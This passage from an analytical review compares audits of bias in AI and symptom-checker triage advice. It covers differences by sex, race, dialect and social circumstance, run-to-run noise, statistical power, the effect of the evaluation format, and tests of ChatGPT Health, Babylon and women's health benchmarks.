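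A flip does not necessarily put a patient in danger. A woman may move from level 3 to level 4 only because she is expected to need fewer tests. The models also matched the nurse's recorded level exactly in only 35% to 44% of cases, and nurses' levels are often wrong. Despite DeepSeek's tilt, its levels corresponded to nearly equal hospital admission rates in women and men.

### The name and the word

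Both words such as "female" and the patient's first name indicated gender to these models. Young and Matthews tested the two separately in DeepSeek and Gemini. In one test they changed only the gender words, so that Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, became Keisha, a 59-year-old man. In another they changed only the name, replacing Keisha with a different name typical of the same gender and race, such as Aaliyah.

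| What changed | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: ratio | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender words only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Both | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |

The gender words alone biased DeepSeek's answers against women, and adding a matching name increased the bias. Swapping one woman's name for another changed almost as many answers but without favouring either name, as random variation would.

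Gemini's results are stranger, because changing one thing flipped more answers than changing two. Young and Matthews think that a name matching the stated gender makes the model's answers more stable, and that the bias against women arises only from the combination. But they ran Gemini's original vignettes through one online service and the partly altered ones through another. Removing the name and gender while keeping the age flipped 18.0% of answers, almost the same as the other two changes. Since three quite different edits had nearly the same effect, the change of service is the likely explanation. The Gemini half of the test is therefore weak evidence about the effect of names.

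### Nurses or models?

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, also swapped patients' sex in emergency records, but did so to learn about nurses. They trained an open-weight model, Mistral NeMo, on triage scores that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had recorded, until it agreed with those scores about as well as human experts usually agree with each other. A second model then rewrote 72,444 records that the first had not seen, to swap the patient's sex. Any difference between the predicted scores for the original and rewritten records should reflect how the nurses had scored men and women.

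The predicted score changed in 8.4% of pairs. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score. When the team repeated the exercise on records from the Boston hospital used in EQUITRIAGE, the difference was 2.2 points.

These figures measure a model trained to imitate nurses, so some of the bias may not have come from the nurses. Some evidence suggests that most of it did. The model's training data included the sex of the triage nurse, and the gap appeared mainly in records from female nurses and was close to zero in records from male nurses. There is no obvious reason why a bias from Mistral NeMo's earlier training would follow that pattern. In Boston, a version trained on records with every mention of sex removed gave men and women almost identical average scores.

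However, contradictory records affected the model's scores about ten times as much as the patient's sex did. When the team rewrote only the notes and left the recorded sex alone, the scores moved towards more urgent by a net 10 to 12 points, whether they changed the patient from male to female or the reverse. The main comparison avoids this contradiction by changing both the notes and the recorded sex, but its one-point effect is small enough that minor flaws in the rewriting could matter. The Boston notes were also discharge notes, written after triage, although the team cut the sections that a triage nurse could not have known about.

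Guerra-Adames and colleagues call their work a feasibility study and don't claim to have shown bias in actual patient care. They propose that clinicians who don't know the patient's sex rescore the same notes. That would be a much better test of the nurses, though a nurse's view of a woman's or a man's pain might still have shaped the notes.

Young and Matthews conclude that the bias in EQUITRIAGE is substantially larger than the 2.1% from this project, but they are comparing a ratio with a net difference. Measured as net differences, Gemini's 1.7% and DeepSeek's 4.4% are of the same order as the 1.1 and 2.2 points in the Bordeaux team's models. They also attribute the earlier result to GPT-4, but the team's first paper, *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), likewise used models trained on real emergency department records.

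The studies agree more closely than their headlines suggest when their results are put on the same scale. Across a broad mix of emergency patients, several models put women at a small net disadvantage, between one and four or five cases in a hundred, while others show no disadvantage or tend to disadvantage men. A gap as large as Claude's 90 points probably occurs only when a complaint has a well-known explanation in one sex and is close to the threshold between two kinds of advice.

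### Homelessness, drugs and psychiatric history

Omar and colleagues (2025) tested social characteristics beyond sex. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the case described them as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

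Most of these differences are toward over-triage, so on urgency alone the models weren't missing these patients. But an illness can still be missed if a mental health assessment replaces a physical examination, and poorer patients who don't get a scan may go undiagnosed. The differences are averages over 1,000 mixed cases, so they can't show whether beliefs about particular diseases caused them.

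Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, found effects in a similar direction in children's triage. They added one phrase at a time to 352 real cases, covering matters such as race, language, insurance or housing, but not sex. They instructed the ten open-weight models to ignore such facts. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave identical answers when they ran the same cases five times, so random variation can't explain why its answers changed when a phrase was added.

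| Phrase added (Qwen2.5-7B) | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Homelessness or unstable housing | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |

Signs of hardship mostly raised the urgency and signs of comfort lowered it. Substance use was the exception, since it made Qwen more likely to lower the urgency. Race made little difference. Adding "White" changed 16% of the answers and adding "Black" changed 19%, so most of the change came from adding any phrase. In an audit that compared only Black patients with patients of unstated race, this effect would have looked like racial bias.

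Jarrett and colleagues (2026) used patients' outcomes to judge when a model's reordering of emergency patients was harmful. Young and Matthews summarise the findings in their pain audit: the model made harmful changes in response to a patient's psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use, but not race, language or insurance. This agrees with the Qwen results on race and substance use. It seems to conflict with them on psychiatric history and homelessness, which both made Qwen more cautious, though the Qwen cases were all children and the models may differ.

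Most of the labels that did harm in Jarrett and colleagues' study do little to predict who gets a heart attack or a stroke. They may do harm by leading clinicians to give less weight to the patient's account, as when a clinician hears that this is the patient's fifth visit this year and assumes the pain is the usual pain. In the earlier calculation, that would be an error in the likelihood ratio, not the prior.

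Some effects depend on the combination of a patient's sex and race. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, examined the two together in emergency triage and found that models favored some groups over others in particular clinical situations. In EQUITRIAGE, DeepSeek's ratio was 2.79 among Hispanic patients and 1.92 among Black patients, so it disadvantaged women in both groups, but more so among Hispanic patients.

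None of these audits tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Wong chose the cheaper, faster versions, reasonably assuming that companies are most likely to build triage tools on them, and several of the EQUITRIAGE models are older still. Audits of other products and tasks have had different results. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes a stress test of ChatGPT Health that found no significant effect of race or gender.

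## Why do other audits find no difference between groups?

The largest null result comes from Young and Matthews, whose earlier triage audit found a bias against women in DeepSeek. In their later pain audit, they gave written cases of people in pain to 17 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for 24 configurations in total. The models rated the pain and decided whether to prescribe an opioid. Each case had eight versions, in which the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the researchers compared the other seven with the White man. Some prompts stated race and sex, and others implied them with a name.

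None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. A non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few cases, so Young and Matthews also checked how large a difference their data could rule out. Every difference in pain severity was equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale, and on 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 were equivalent within a quarter of a point. Six differences were significant within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients, the reverse of what Hoffman and colleagues found in medical trainees with false beliefs about biology.

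The opioid results are less certain. The first part of the audit, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between groups. On the 50 clinician-written cases, the margin had to be about 16 points to cover every difference. Results varied far more between models than between groups. The White man got the high dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Running the same Gemma model through a different service, at higher numerical precision, raised its high-dose rate by about 25 points. In this task, a patient's treatment seems to depend more on which model the hospital installs than on race or sex.

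This is good evidence that these models don't discount pain in Black patients when the prompt is short and clear. It is much weaker evidence about stereotyped priors, because in many of the cases the models were given the cause of the pain and didn't have to diagnose it. One patient had a thigh fracture visible on X-ray, another had known sickle cell disease, and a third was recovering from an appendectomy.

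Audits can also miss bias if they record only severity ratings and not triage advice. In Wong's headache experiment, the advice to young men and women differed enormously, but the severity ratings hardly differed. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found a similar pattern across languages. A model received the same case 30 times in each of six languages and recommended the emergency room in 30% of English and Arabic runs but never in Hindi or Japanese. Its average severity rating stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 in every language.

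### How much can a small audit rule out?

Ito and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, ran one of the first such audits. They tested GPT-4 on 45 typical vignettes, with and without a sentence stating the patient's race. GPT-4 chose the right level of urgency in 62.2% of cases when the patient was Black and 66.7% when the patient was White. They concluded that racial bias in GPT-4's decisions was probably absent or relatively small.

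The data don't support much confidence that there is no difference between groups. The 95% intervals run from 46.5% to 76.2% for Black patients and from 51.0% to 80.0% for White patients. Only 15 of the vignettes were emergencies, and GPT-4 recognised 11 of them in Black patients and 12 in White patients.

One audit of GPT-4 used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where stating the patient's race turned a right answer wrong, or the reverse. The test can't reach significance with fewer than six such cases, even if they all go the same way. To find a significant difference among the 15 emergencies, GPT-4 would have had to miss at least six more of them when the patient was Black, a gap of 40 percentage points.

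The cases were also probably too easy to reveal a stereotyped prior, since GPT-4 diagnosed all 45 correctly for every racial group. When Ito and colleagues repeated the vignettes without mentioning race, GPT-4 gave the same triage answer all three times in only 36 of the 45 cases. A difference of two cases between Black and White patients is well within that variation.

### How often does a model change its own answer?

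*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise floor, which is how often a model's decisions differ between identical runs. The researchers ran 16 vignettes ten times each through a clinical agent, a model that works through triage, tests and prescribing in steps. Two runs of the same vignette led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor maker predicted it. Setting the temperature to zero removed the noise from three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but not from a model they accessed online.

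How much a flip rate shows depends on the floor. In an invented example, an audit gives a model 1,000 different vignettes, each once with a male patient and once with a female patient, and asks whether the patient should go to the emergency room. The answer changes in 100 pairs, a flip rate of 10%. If the floor is 9%, about 90 pairs would have changed anyway, give or take nine, so the extra ten are little evidence that the patient's sex affected the answer.

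Now suppose that in 70 of those 100 pairs only the man was sent to the emergency room, and in 30 only the woman. Random changes should go either way equally often, so a split this uneven would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 audits. The model sends 40 fewer women than men to the emergency room per 1,000 pairs, although its flip rate is barely higher than random variation would produce.

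The reason is simple algebra. If the model sends the man with probability p and the woman with probability q, the chance that exactly one of them is sent is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average floor of the two versions + (p − q)²

The gap between the man and the woman adds only its square to the flip rate. A uniform gap of 4 percentage points adds 0.16 points, and a gap of 10 points adds 1 point. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness, and they recommend testing the direction of the changes separately.

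Testing whether answers change in a consistent direction also takes many cases. With a floor of 8.7%, an audit needs about 289 vignettes to expect even 25 changed answers, and at least 18 of those would have to change in the same direction to reach significance.

Even when a model gives identical answers on repeated runs, it can be unclear why adding a phrase changes them. Aljohani and colleagues ran each case through GPT-OSS-120B five times and got the same answer every time. Adding a phrase about the patient's background or circumstances changed 41% of the answers, about half towards more urgent and half towards less, so the average change was almost zero. The model may have been reacting to the social facts, or to any added phrase, as Qwen mostly seemed to. Adding an irrelevant phrase of the same length would help to tell which.

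### Does it matter how the prompt signals race or sex?

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race in four ways: a name, a stated label, African American English, and earlier conversations with the user. They tested three models on salary, legal and health questions, including whether to see a doctor. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue clearly favoured Black users while another clearly favoured White users. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time for race and almost a quarter of the time for gender.

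Audits that use names to signal race may find no difference because many models don't infer race from the names. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race from names typical of Black Americans, it answered "Black" in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated the user's race, it did so 99% of the time.

Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from African American English, but dialect shifted its answers more than those of either other model. It seems to have reacted to the wording itself. A patient who gets worse advice because of how they write is no better off if the model never guessed their race. Most vignettes are in standard English, and the pain audit tested only labels and names, so neither would reveal this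 effect.

Using only one name per group can also create a false finding. In the pain audit, Gemma 3 appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than the White man's. Young and Matthews had used two names for the White man, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. Todd Walsh's pain was rated about the same as everyone else's. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men.

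### Can the audit itself create or hide a difference?

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how much the form of the question matters. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients, changing only the names. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four cases by priority. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

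The models ranked the four cases equal every time when only the names differed, but they also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so these ties don't show that the models are fair. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker cases, which the models described that way only 2% of the time. In those rankings, the advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest effect of race or sex.

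For emergency patients, the evidence of no difference between groups is much stronger in the ratings than in the rankings. Black and White patients' ratings differed by 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.021. The rankings could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a place or more. To check that their method could find a real bias, the two researchers planted differences in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish differences of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

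A model that ignores added information would also pass a fairness test. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this by adding facts that should raise the urgency. A Qwen model they had trained for triage rarely changed its answer when given social details, but it chose a more urgent level in every case when they added that the child was having a seizure. In a pilot of the pain audit, by contrast, the vignettes included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a model that copies a number can't show bias in judging pain.

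### What can an average hide?

Even a large, well-run audit can miss a stereotype about one disease if it averages results across many complaints. In another invented example, a model faces 50 different complaints and treats men and women identically for 49 of them. The fiftieth has a well-known, less urgent explanation in women, and for that complaint the model sends women to the emergency room 60 percentage points less often than men. The average gap across all 50 complaints is 1.2 points, which would easily count as equivalent under the ten-point margin that Young and Matthews used for opioid decisions.

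Young and Matthews's test for the 50 clinician-written cases is a reasonable way to check whether a model treats groups differently across cases in general, but it can't find a problem confined to one complaint. They averaged the responses to each case, then calculated how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each case's difference were random. If only one case differs, reversing its sign gives an average of the same size, so the P value is always 1, however many times each complaint is run. At least six of the 50 cases would have to show the gap to reach P < .05, before any correction for multiple tests.

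Opposite errors can also cancel out in an average. A model that under-triages women with chest pain and men with eating disorders could have an average gap of zero between men and women while missing patients in both groups. The gap does differ by condition in at least one model, DeepSeek, whose bias against women was much stronger for chest pain than overall.

Many audits also leave out the complaints where this problem is most likely. Tonneau and colleagues used only health questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender, and Young and Matthews left sex-linked complaints out of their triage comparisons. This makes sense when measuring bias, since an answer that changes with the patient's group might otherwise be correct. But an exaggerated prior does the most damage on complaints where the groups really do differ.

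### Have newer models lost the bias?

The rival explanation is that developers have mostly trained this bias out of their models, and that the striking exceptions come from cases chosen to produce them. Past pain audits support the first part. Young and Matthews cite earlier work in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients' pain differently by race and gender, and a later study that found no such differences in GPT-4 and Gemini. Their own audit covered many more models, and its results were also largely null. It found a small tilt towards Black patients, which was weaker when only a name indicated race. We would expect this if training had taught models to be careful with explicit labels. Vohra and Ravikiran's results for newer models and the null result for ChatGPT Health also fit this explanation.

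The second part is also partly right. Wong tested only one complaint, so we can't assume similar gaps for back pain or a cough. But the gap Wong found for that complaint is still real.

The age of the models doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. The three models in Wong's experiment are newer than the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models in the pain audit, yet they showed much larger differences. The task is a better explanation, since Wong's models had to work out what was wrong with the patient and the models in the pain audit mostly did not. Larger size and medical training don't guarantee consistent answers either. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, which was trained on medical text, changed 41% of its answers when Aljohani and colleagues added a phrase, compared with 16% for a general model about a quarter of its size.

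For race, the null results now outweigh the evidence that current models rate pain lower or give less urgent advice when a short prompt states or implies that the patient is Black. Few audits have tested dialect or longer records. For sex, every null result described here is compatible with large gaps in a few complaints, and it's unclear how many complaints have such gaps. Researchers could find out by listing complaints in advance, ranking them by how much more common the main less urgent explanation is in one sex, and measuring the gap in advice for each. The gap should be larger for complaints where that difference is larger if Wong is right about the cause, but not if the headache case is a fluke.

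## Do symptom checkers and chatbots recognise atypical presentations?

Because a counterfactual test keeps the symptoms the same, it can't show what happens when an illness looks different in women. A model could pass every such test and still miss more women than men, if it handles unusual symptoms badly and more of the women have them. For any group,

share of ill people missed = (share with textbook symptoms × miss rate for textbook symptoms) + (share with atypical symptoms × miss rate for atypical symptoms)

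A counterfactual test compares miss rates between groups but doesn't account for the share of each group that has atypical symptoms. To measure how much worse a tool does on atypical symptoms, researchers need cases that range from typical to atypical, preferably from real patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

### Older symptom checkers

Semigran and colleagues (2015) ran the best-known audit of symptom checkers, testing 23 tools on 45 vignettes. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* describes the vignettes as evenly split between emergencies, less urgent problems and complaints treatable at home. The tools gave the right level of urgency 57% of the time and erred on the side of caution, according to *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*. They listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of cases. Physicians did so in 72%, according to *Digital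 and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a review that found poor diagnostic accuracy in almost every study it covered.

We can learn little about atypical cases from these averages. Semigran and colleagues compared common diseases with rare ones, but a common disease can also present atypically.

Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, broke their results down by both typicality and sex. They entered the recorded symptoms of 100 consecutive heart attack patients at a London hospital into eight symptom checkers, seven of which gave triage advice. They called a case atypical if the patient had burning chest pain or no chest pain. They counted a tool's advice as correct if it recommended emergency services or was the most urgent advice the tool could give.

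| Patients | Number | Correct triage advice | Heart attack listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, typical | 65 | 89% | 52% |
| Women, typical | 19 | 87% | 55% |
| Men, atypical | 11 | 61% | 31% |
| Women, atypical | 5 | 34% | 10% |

Overall, the tools gave correct advice in 88% of typical cases and 53% of atypical ones. (The abstract gives 84% for typical cases, but only 88% is consistent with the paper's other figures.) When the pain was typical, the patient's sex made almost no difference, as we would expect if the symptoms are strong enough evidence to outweigh any prior.

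The figure for women with atypical presentations is alarming, but it comes from only five women. The seven tools gave 12 correct answers out of 35 for these women, compared with 47 out of 77 for men with atypical presentations, and seven answers about the same woman are not independent evidence. The women may also have had different symptoms from the men. The researchers did not re-enter each woman's symptoms as a man's, which would have shown whether the tools were reacting to her sex or to her symptoms.

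The audit included nobody with a harmless cause of chest pain, so a tool that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 100%. The researchers did not analyse ethnicity, and only four patients were recorded as Black. They collected the results in April 2021, and the tools have probably changed since.

Still, the overall gap between typical and atypical cases is large enough to use in the formula above. Among younger heart attack patients, about 12% of women and 8% of men have no chest pain. If a tool gave both sexes the same advice for the same symptoms, and missed 12% of typical cases and 47% of atypical ones, it would miss about 162 of every 1,000 women and 148 of every 1,000 men. The difference in symptoms alone would therefore produce a gap of only about 1.4 percentage points between the sexes. In both sexes, the miss rate would be 35 points higher for atypical patients than for typical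 ones.

### Babylon's advice to a man and a woman

In 2019, doctors criticised a symptom checker made by Babylon Health, which also ran an online GP service for the NHS. Two accounts of the original report in The Times, pharmaphorum's *NHS GP app under fire over Cummings links and chest pain diagnosis* and Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised*, give the same main details. The doctors described a 60-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain. If the smoker was a woman, the app suggested a panic attack or inflammation and told her to contact her GP within six hours if the symptoms lasted, but if the smoker was a man, it said he might be having a heart attack and should go to an emergency department.

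Babylon's chief medical officer, Mobasher Butt, replied that the checker told patients the most likely causes of their symptoms, while a GP concentrates on ruling out the most serious ones. In a blog post that Sharkey quotes, the company said the tool was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario".

This may explain the two lists of causes, but it doesn't justify the difference in urgency. Even if a panic attack was the most likely explanation for the woman's symptoms, her chance of a heart attack could still have been well above the action threshold. Butt also said the checker indicated whether the most serious possible cause needed a hospital visit, which is hard to reconcile with the advice it gave the woman.

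The app also missed possible heart problems in men. *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020) reports a test by David Watkins, a cancer doctor who had been posting videos of the chatbot's mistakes. He posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had central chest pain at rest. The chatbot suggested an inflamed stomach and did not mention his heart. Medical Brief describes another test, of an obese 66-year-old male smoker with sudden chest pain and heavy sweating. The app suggested that nine in ten people with similar symptoms were having a panic attack.

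Babylon called Watkins a troll and said he had run about 2,400 tests and raised concerns about fewer than 100 of the results. These numbers don't give an error rate for real patients, because he chose the cases himself. But the failures with men suggest that the app's problem went beyond a stereotype about women. These were not difficult cases, since sudden chest pain in an older smoker is close to the textbook picture of a heart attack.

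### ChatGPT-4 and 25 unusual cases

*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of a language model on 25 real cases from a Japanese medical journal. All were common diseases with unusual symptoms, and doctors had initially misdiagnosed them. Two physicians sorted the cases into four levels by how unusual they were, and ChatGPT-4 then listed the likely diagnoses for each case. The journal had published the cases only a week earlier, so the model had probably not seen them in training.

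The correct diagnosis was among the first five in 67% of the least unusual cases, falling to 44%, 25% and 17% as the cases became more unusual. Each level had only four to nine cases. The 67% figure may be too low, because the paper's list of cases shows five correct answers out of six at that level (83%), and that count is consistent with its overall total of 11 out of 25.

The decline is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two less unusual and two more unusual levels was barely significant (P = .048), and an exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives a P value of about .10. The most unusual cases also included leukaemia, rectal cancer and a tear in the aorta, which may have been harder to diagnose for other reasons. No one asked ChatGPT-4 how urgently the patients needed care. For a 55-year-old woman with an atypical heart attack,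 it listed the right diagnosis second, which should be high enough to send her to hospital.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies that were still developing

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, went through a much larger test within days of its launch in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark, for example from someone playing down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care. This produced 960 responses.

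The tool had to choose one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had already agreed on the right answers. For half of the scenarios, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. Only two of the remaining scenarios were definite emergencies. The researchers later added four classic emergencies.

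| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

(In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.)

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That figure comes from the first two rows, where 33 of 64 responses were misses, 28 of them for asthma. With the classic emergencies included, the tool under-triaged about one response in six. In the study's published peer review, a referee pointed out that the emergencies covered only two conditions. The referee also noted that the variants hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses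 were a less demanding test than the number implies.

The tool's explanations show how it missed the asthma attack. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and in the version with test results, blood oxygen was low. ChatGPT Health repeatedly described it as reassuring that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining the neck muscles to breathe. It seems to have treated the absence of textbook signs of a severe attack as strong evidence against danger. This resembles the error of undervalued symptoms, but it concerns the severity of the illness rather than the diagnosis. The tool also recognised ketoacidosis in some of the cases it under-triaged, so the study is better evidence about illnesses that are still getting worse than about diseases that are hard to recognise.

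Including test results did not always improve the tool's advice. All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with test results. In scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the tool showed a crisis alert in all 16 responses to one person who had identified a method, but in none once the message included test results. Test results did, however, reduce false alarms. For patients who could safely stay at home, the tool recommended more urgent care than needed in 95% of responses without test results and 34% with them.

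Among the unambiguous cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged women in 19 of 112 responses and men in 16 of 112. The odds ratio for women was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with anything from about half the men's odds to more than seven times them. The counts for race were the same, with 19 misses for Black patients and 16 for white patients. But the prompts never stated that a patient was white, so the test compared Black patients with patients of unstated race, and its null result offers little reassurance. Men and women also had identical symptoms in every scenario, so the study, like other counterfactual tests, could not show whether the tool misses presentations that differ by sex.

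Of the four changes, only the remark playing down the symptoms had a significant effect. In cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13% of responses with the remark and 3% without it. People whose illness doesn't look serious may well hear such remarks more often.

### The same emergencies in other formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues required the tool to answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these restrictions mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the original vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four formats. In two of the formats, the models answered freely. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then each assigned every free answer to one of the four levels. The table covers the four vignettes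 behind the original study's headline result: asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without test results.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged, all four vignettes | Asthma, symptoms only: sent to emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 17% | 4 of 12 |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 1 of 6 |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 50% | 0 of 12 |
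| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter only | 21% | 2 of 12 |

The right comparison for these rates is ChatGPT Health's earlier result on the same four prompts, of which it under-triaged one. The original 52% pools 16 variants of each vignette, whereas Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the basic variant. They did not test ChatGPT Health themselves.

In the patient-style free-text format, every answer that counted as under-triage was placed in the 24-to-48-hour category, though the advice was usually more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to choose between the emergency room now and a doctor within two days. Many of the under-triage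 ratings may come from this gap in the scale. But the models generated a new answer for each format, so their advice may also have changed, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

Free-text answers aren't always scored as less safe than multiple-choice answers. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma vignette, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 runs when they could answer freely.

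The only result that held in every format was that the models, when given only symptoms, usually did not send the asthma patient to the emergency room. Even this may not be an error, because the clinician who checked a sample of the answers did not think the patient needed to go. When the original prompt included test results, the models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. Asking about oxygen levels or peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) might therefore have shown whether the patient needed to go. Over a third of the free-text answers to the full set of 60 vignettes included a question for the patient, but the experiment did not allow replies.

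### Two benchmarks on women's health

Benchmarks about women's health might test whether models recognise atypical presentations in women. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 models failed about 60% of the time. To build the benchmark, experts wrote 345 questions, sent each to one randomly chosen model, and kept 96 that produced a wrong answer. Because this selection favoured hard questions, the 28% failure rate in that first round is a better guide to how often models go wrong, although the experts were already looking for flaws. The 60% does suggest that models share weaknesses, since other models often fail questions that one model has failed.

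One of the questions does depend on noticing an unexpected clue. The model had to choose a drug, from a class that can harm a fetus, for an emergency room patient with heart failure and fluid in the lungs. An ultrasound device had picked up "two heart tones", but the question didn't mention that the patient was pregnant. The model recommended a drug and a dose without recognising the pregnancy.

Gruber and colleagues call missed urgency a universal weakness of the models, but they base this on nine questions. In *WHBench*, by contrast, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) found that the 22 models they tested passed the criterion for recognising urgency in 89% to 100% of responses, though the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored only 72% overall. Differences in method may explain much of this contrast. Maurya and colleagues also wrote their 47 questions to expose known weaknesses, but did not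 keep only those that models had failed. Their prompt told the models to flag urgent conditions, and few of the questions describe an emergency.

Neither benchmark includes matching questions about men, so they don't show whether models serve women worse than men. Most of the questions in *WHBench* are about fertility, pregnancy, contraception and menopause, and none is about heart attacks. A model could answer them all correctly and still miss a heart attack in a woman who has nausea and breathlessness but no chest pain.

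### When patients use their own words

Patients can also seem atypical because of how they describe an ordinary illness. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model write three versions of 1,000 medical exam cases: one in clinical language, one as a patient's account full of money and work worries, and one that drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphors. Twelve open-weight models answered a multiple-choice question about each version.

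Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical version, 54.6% for the patient account with money worries and 53.1% for the one with cultural framing. Every model did worse on both patient accounts, and the drop was no smaller for larger models. In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." When given the clinical version, which describes the patient as having no hallucinations, 8 of 11 models answered correctly. When given the patient's version, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

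The wording may not be the only cause. The patient accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, often added details, and came from a model running at a higher temperature. The researchers checked length and added details, and neither explained the gap. In 84 cases, the account with money worries happened to include the whole original vignette, and the models still did 6.8 points worse on it than on the clinical version, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But AI wrote all the accounts, and the physicians who checked them found the cultural version the least realistic.

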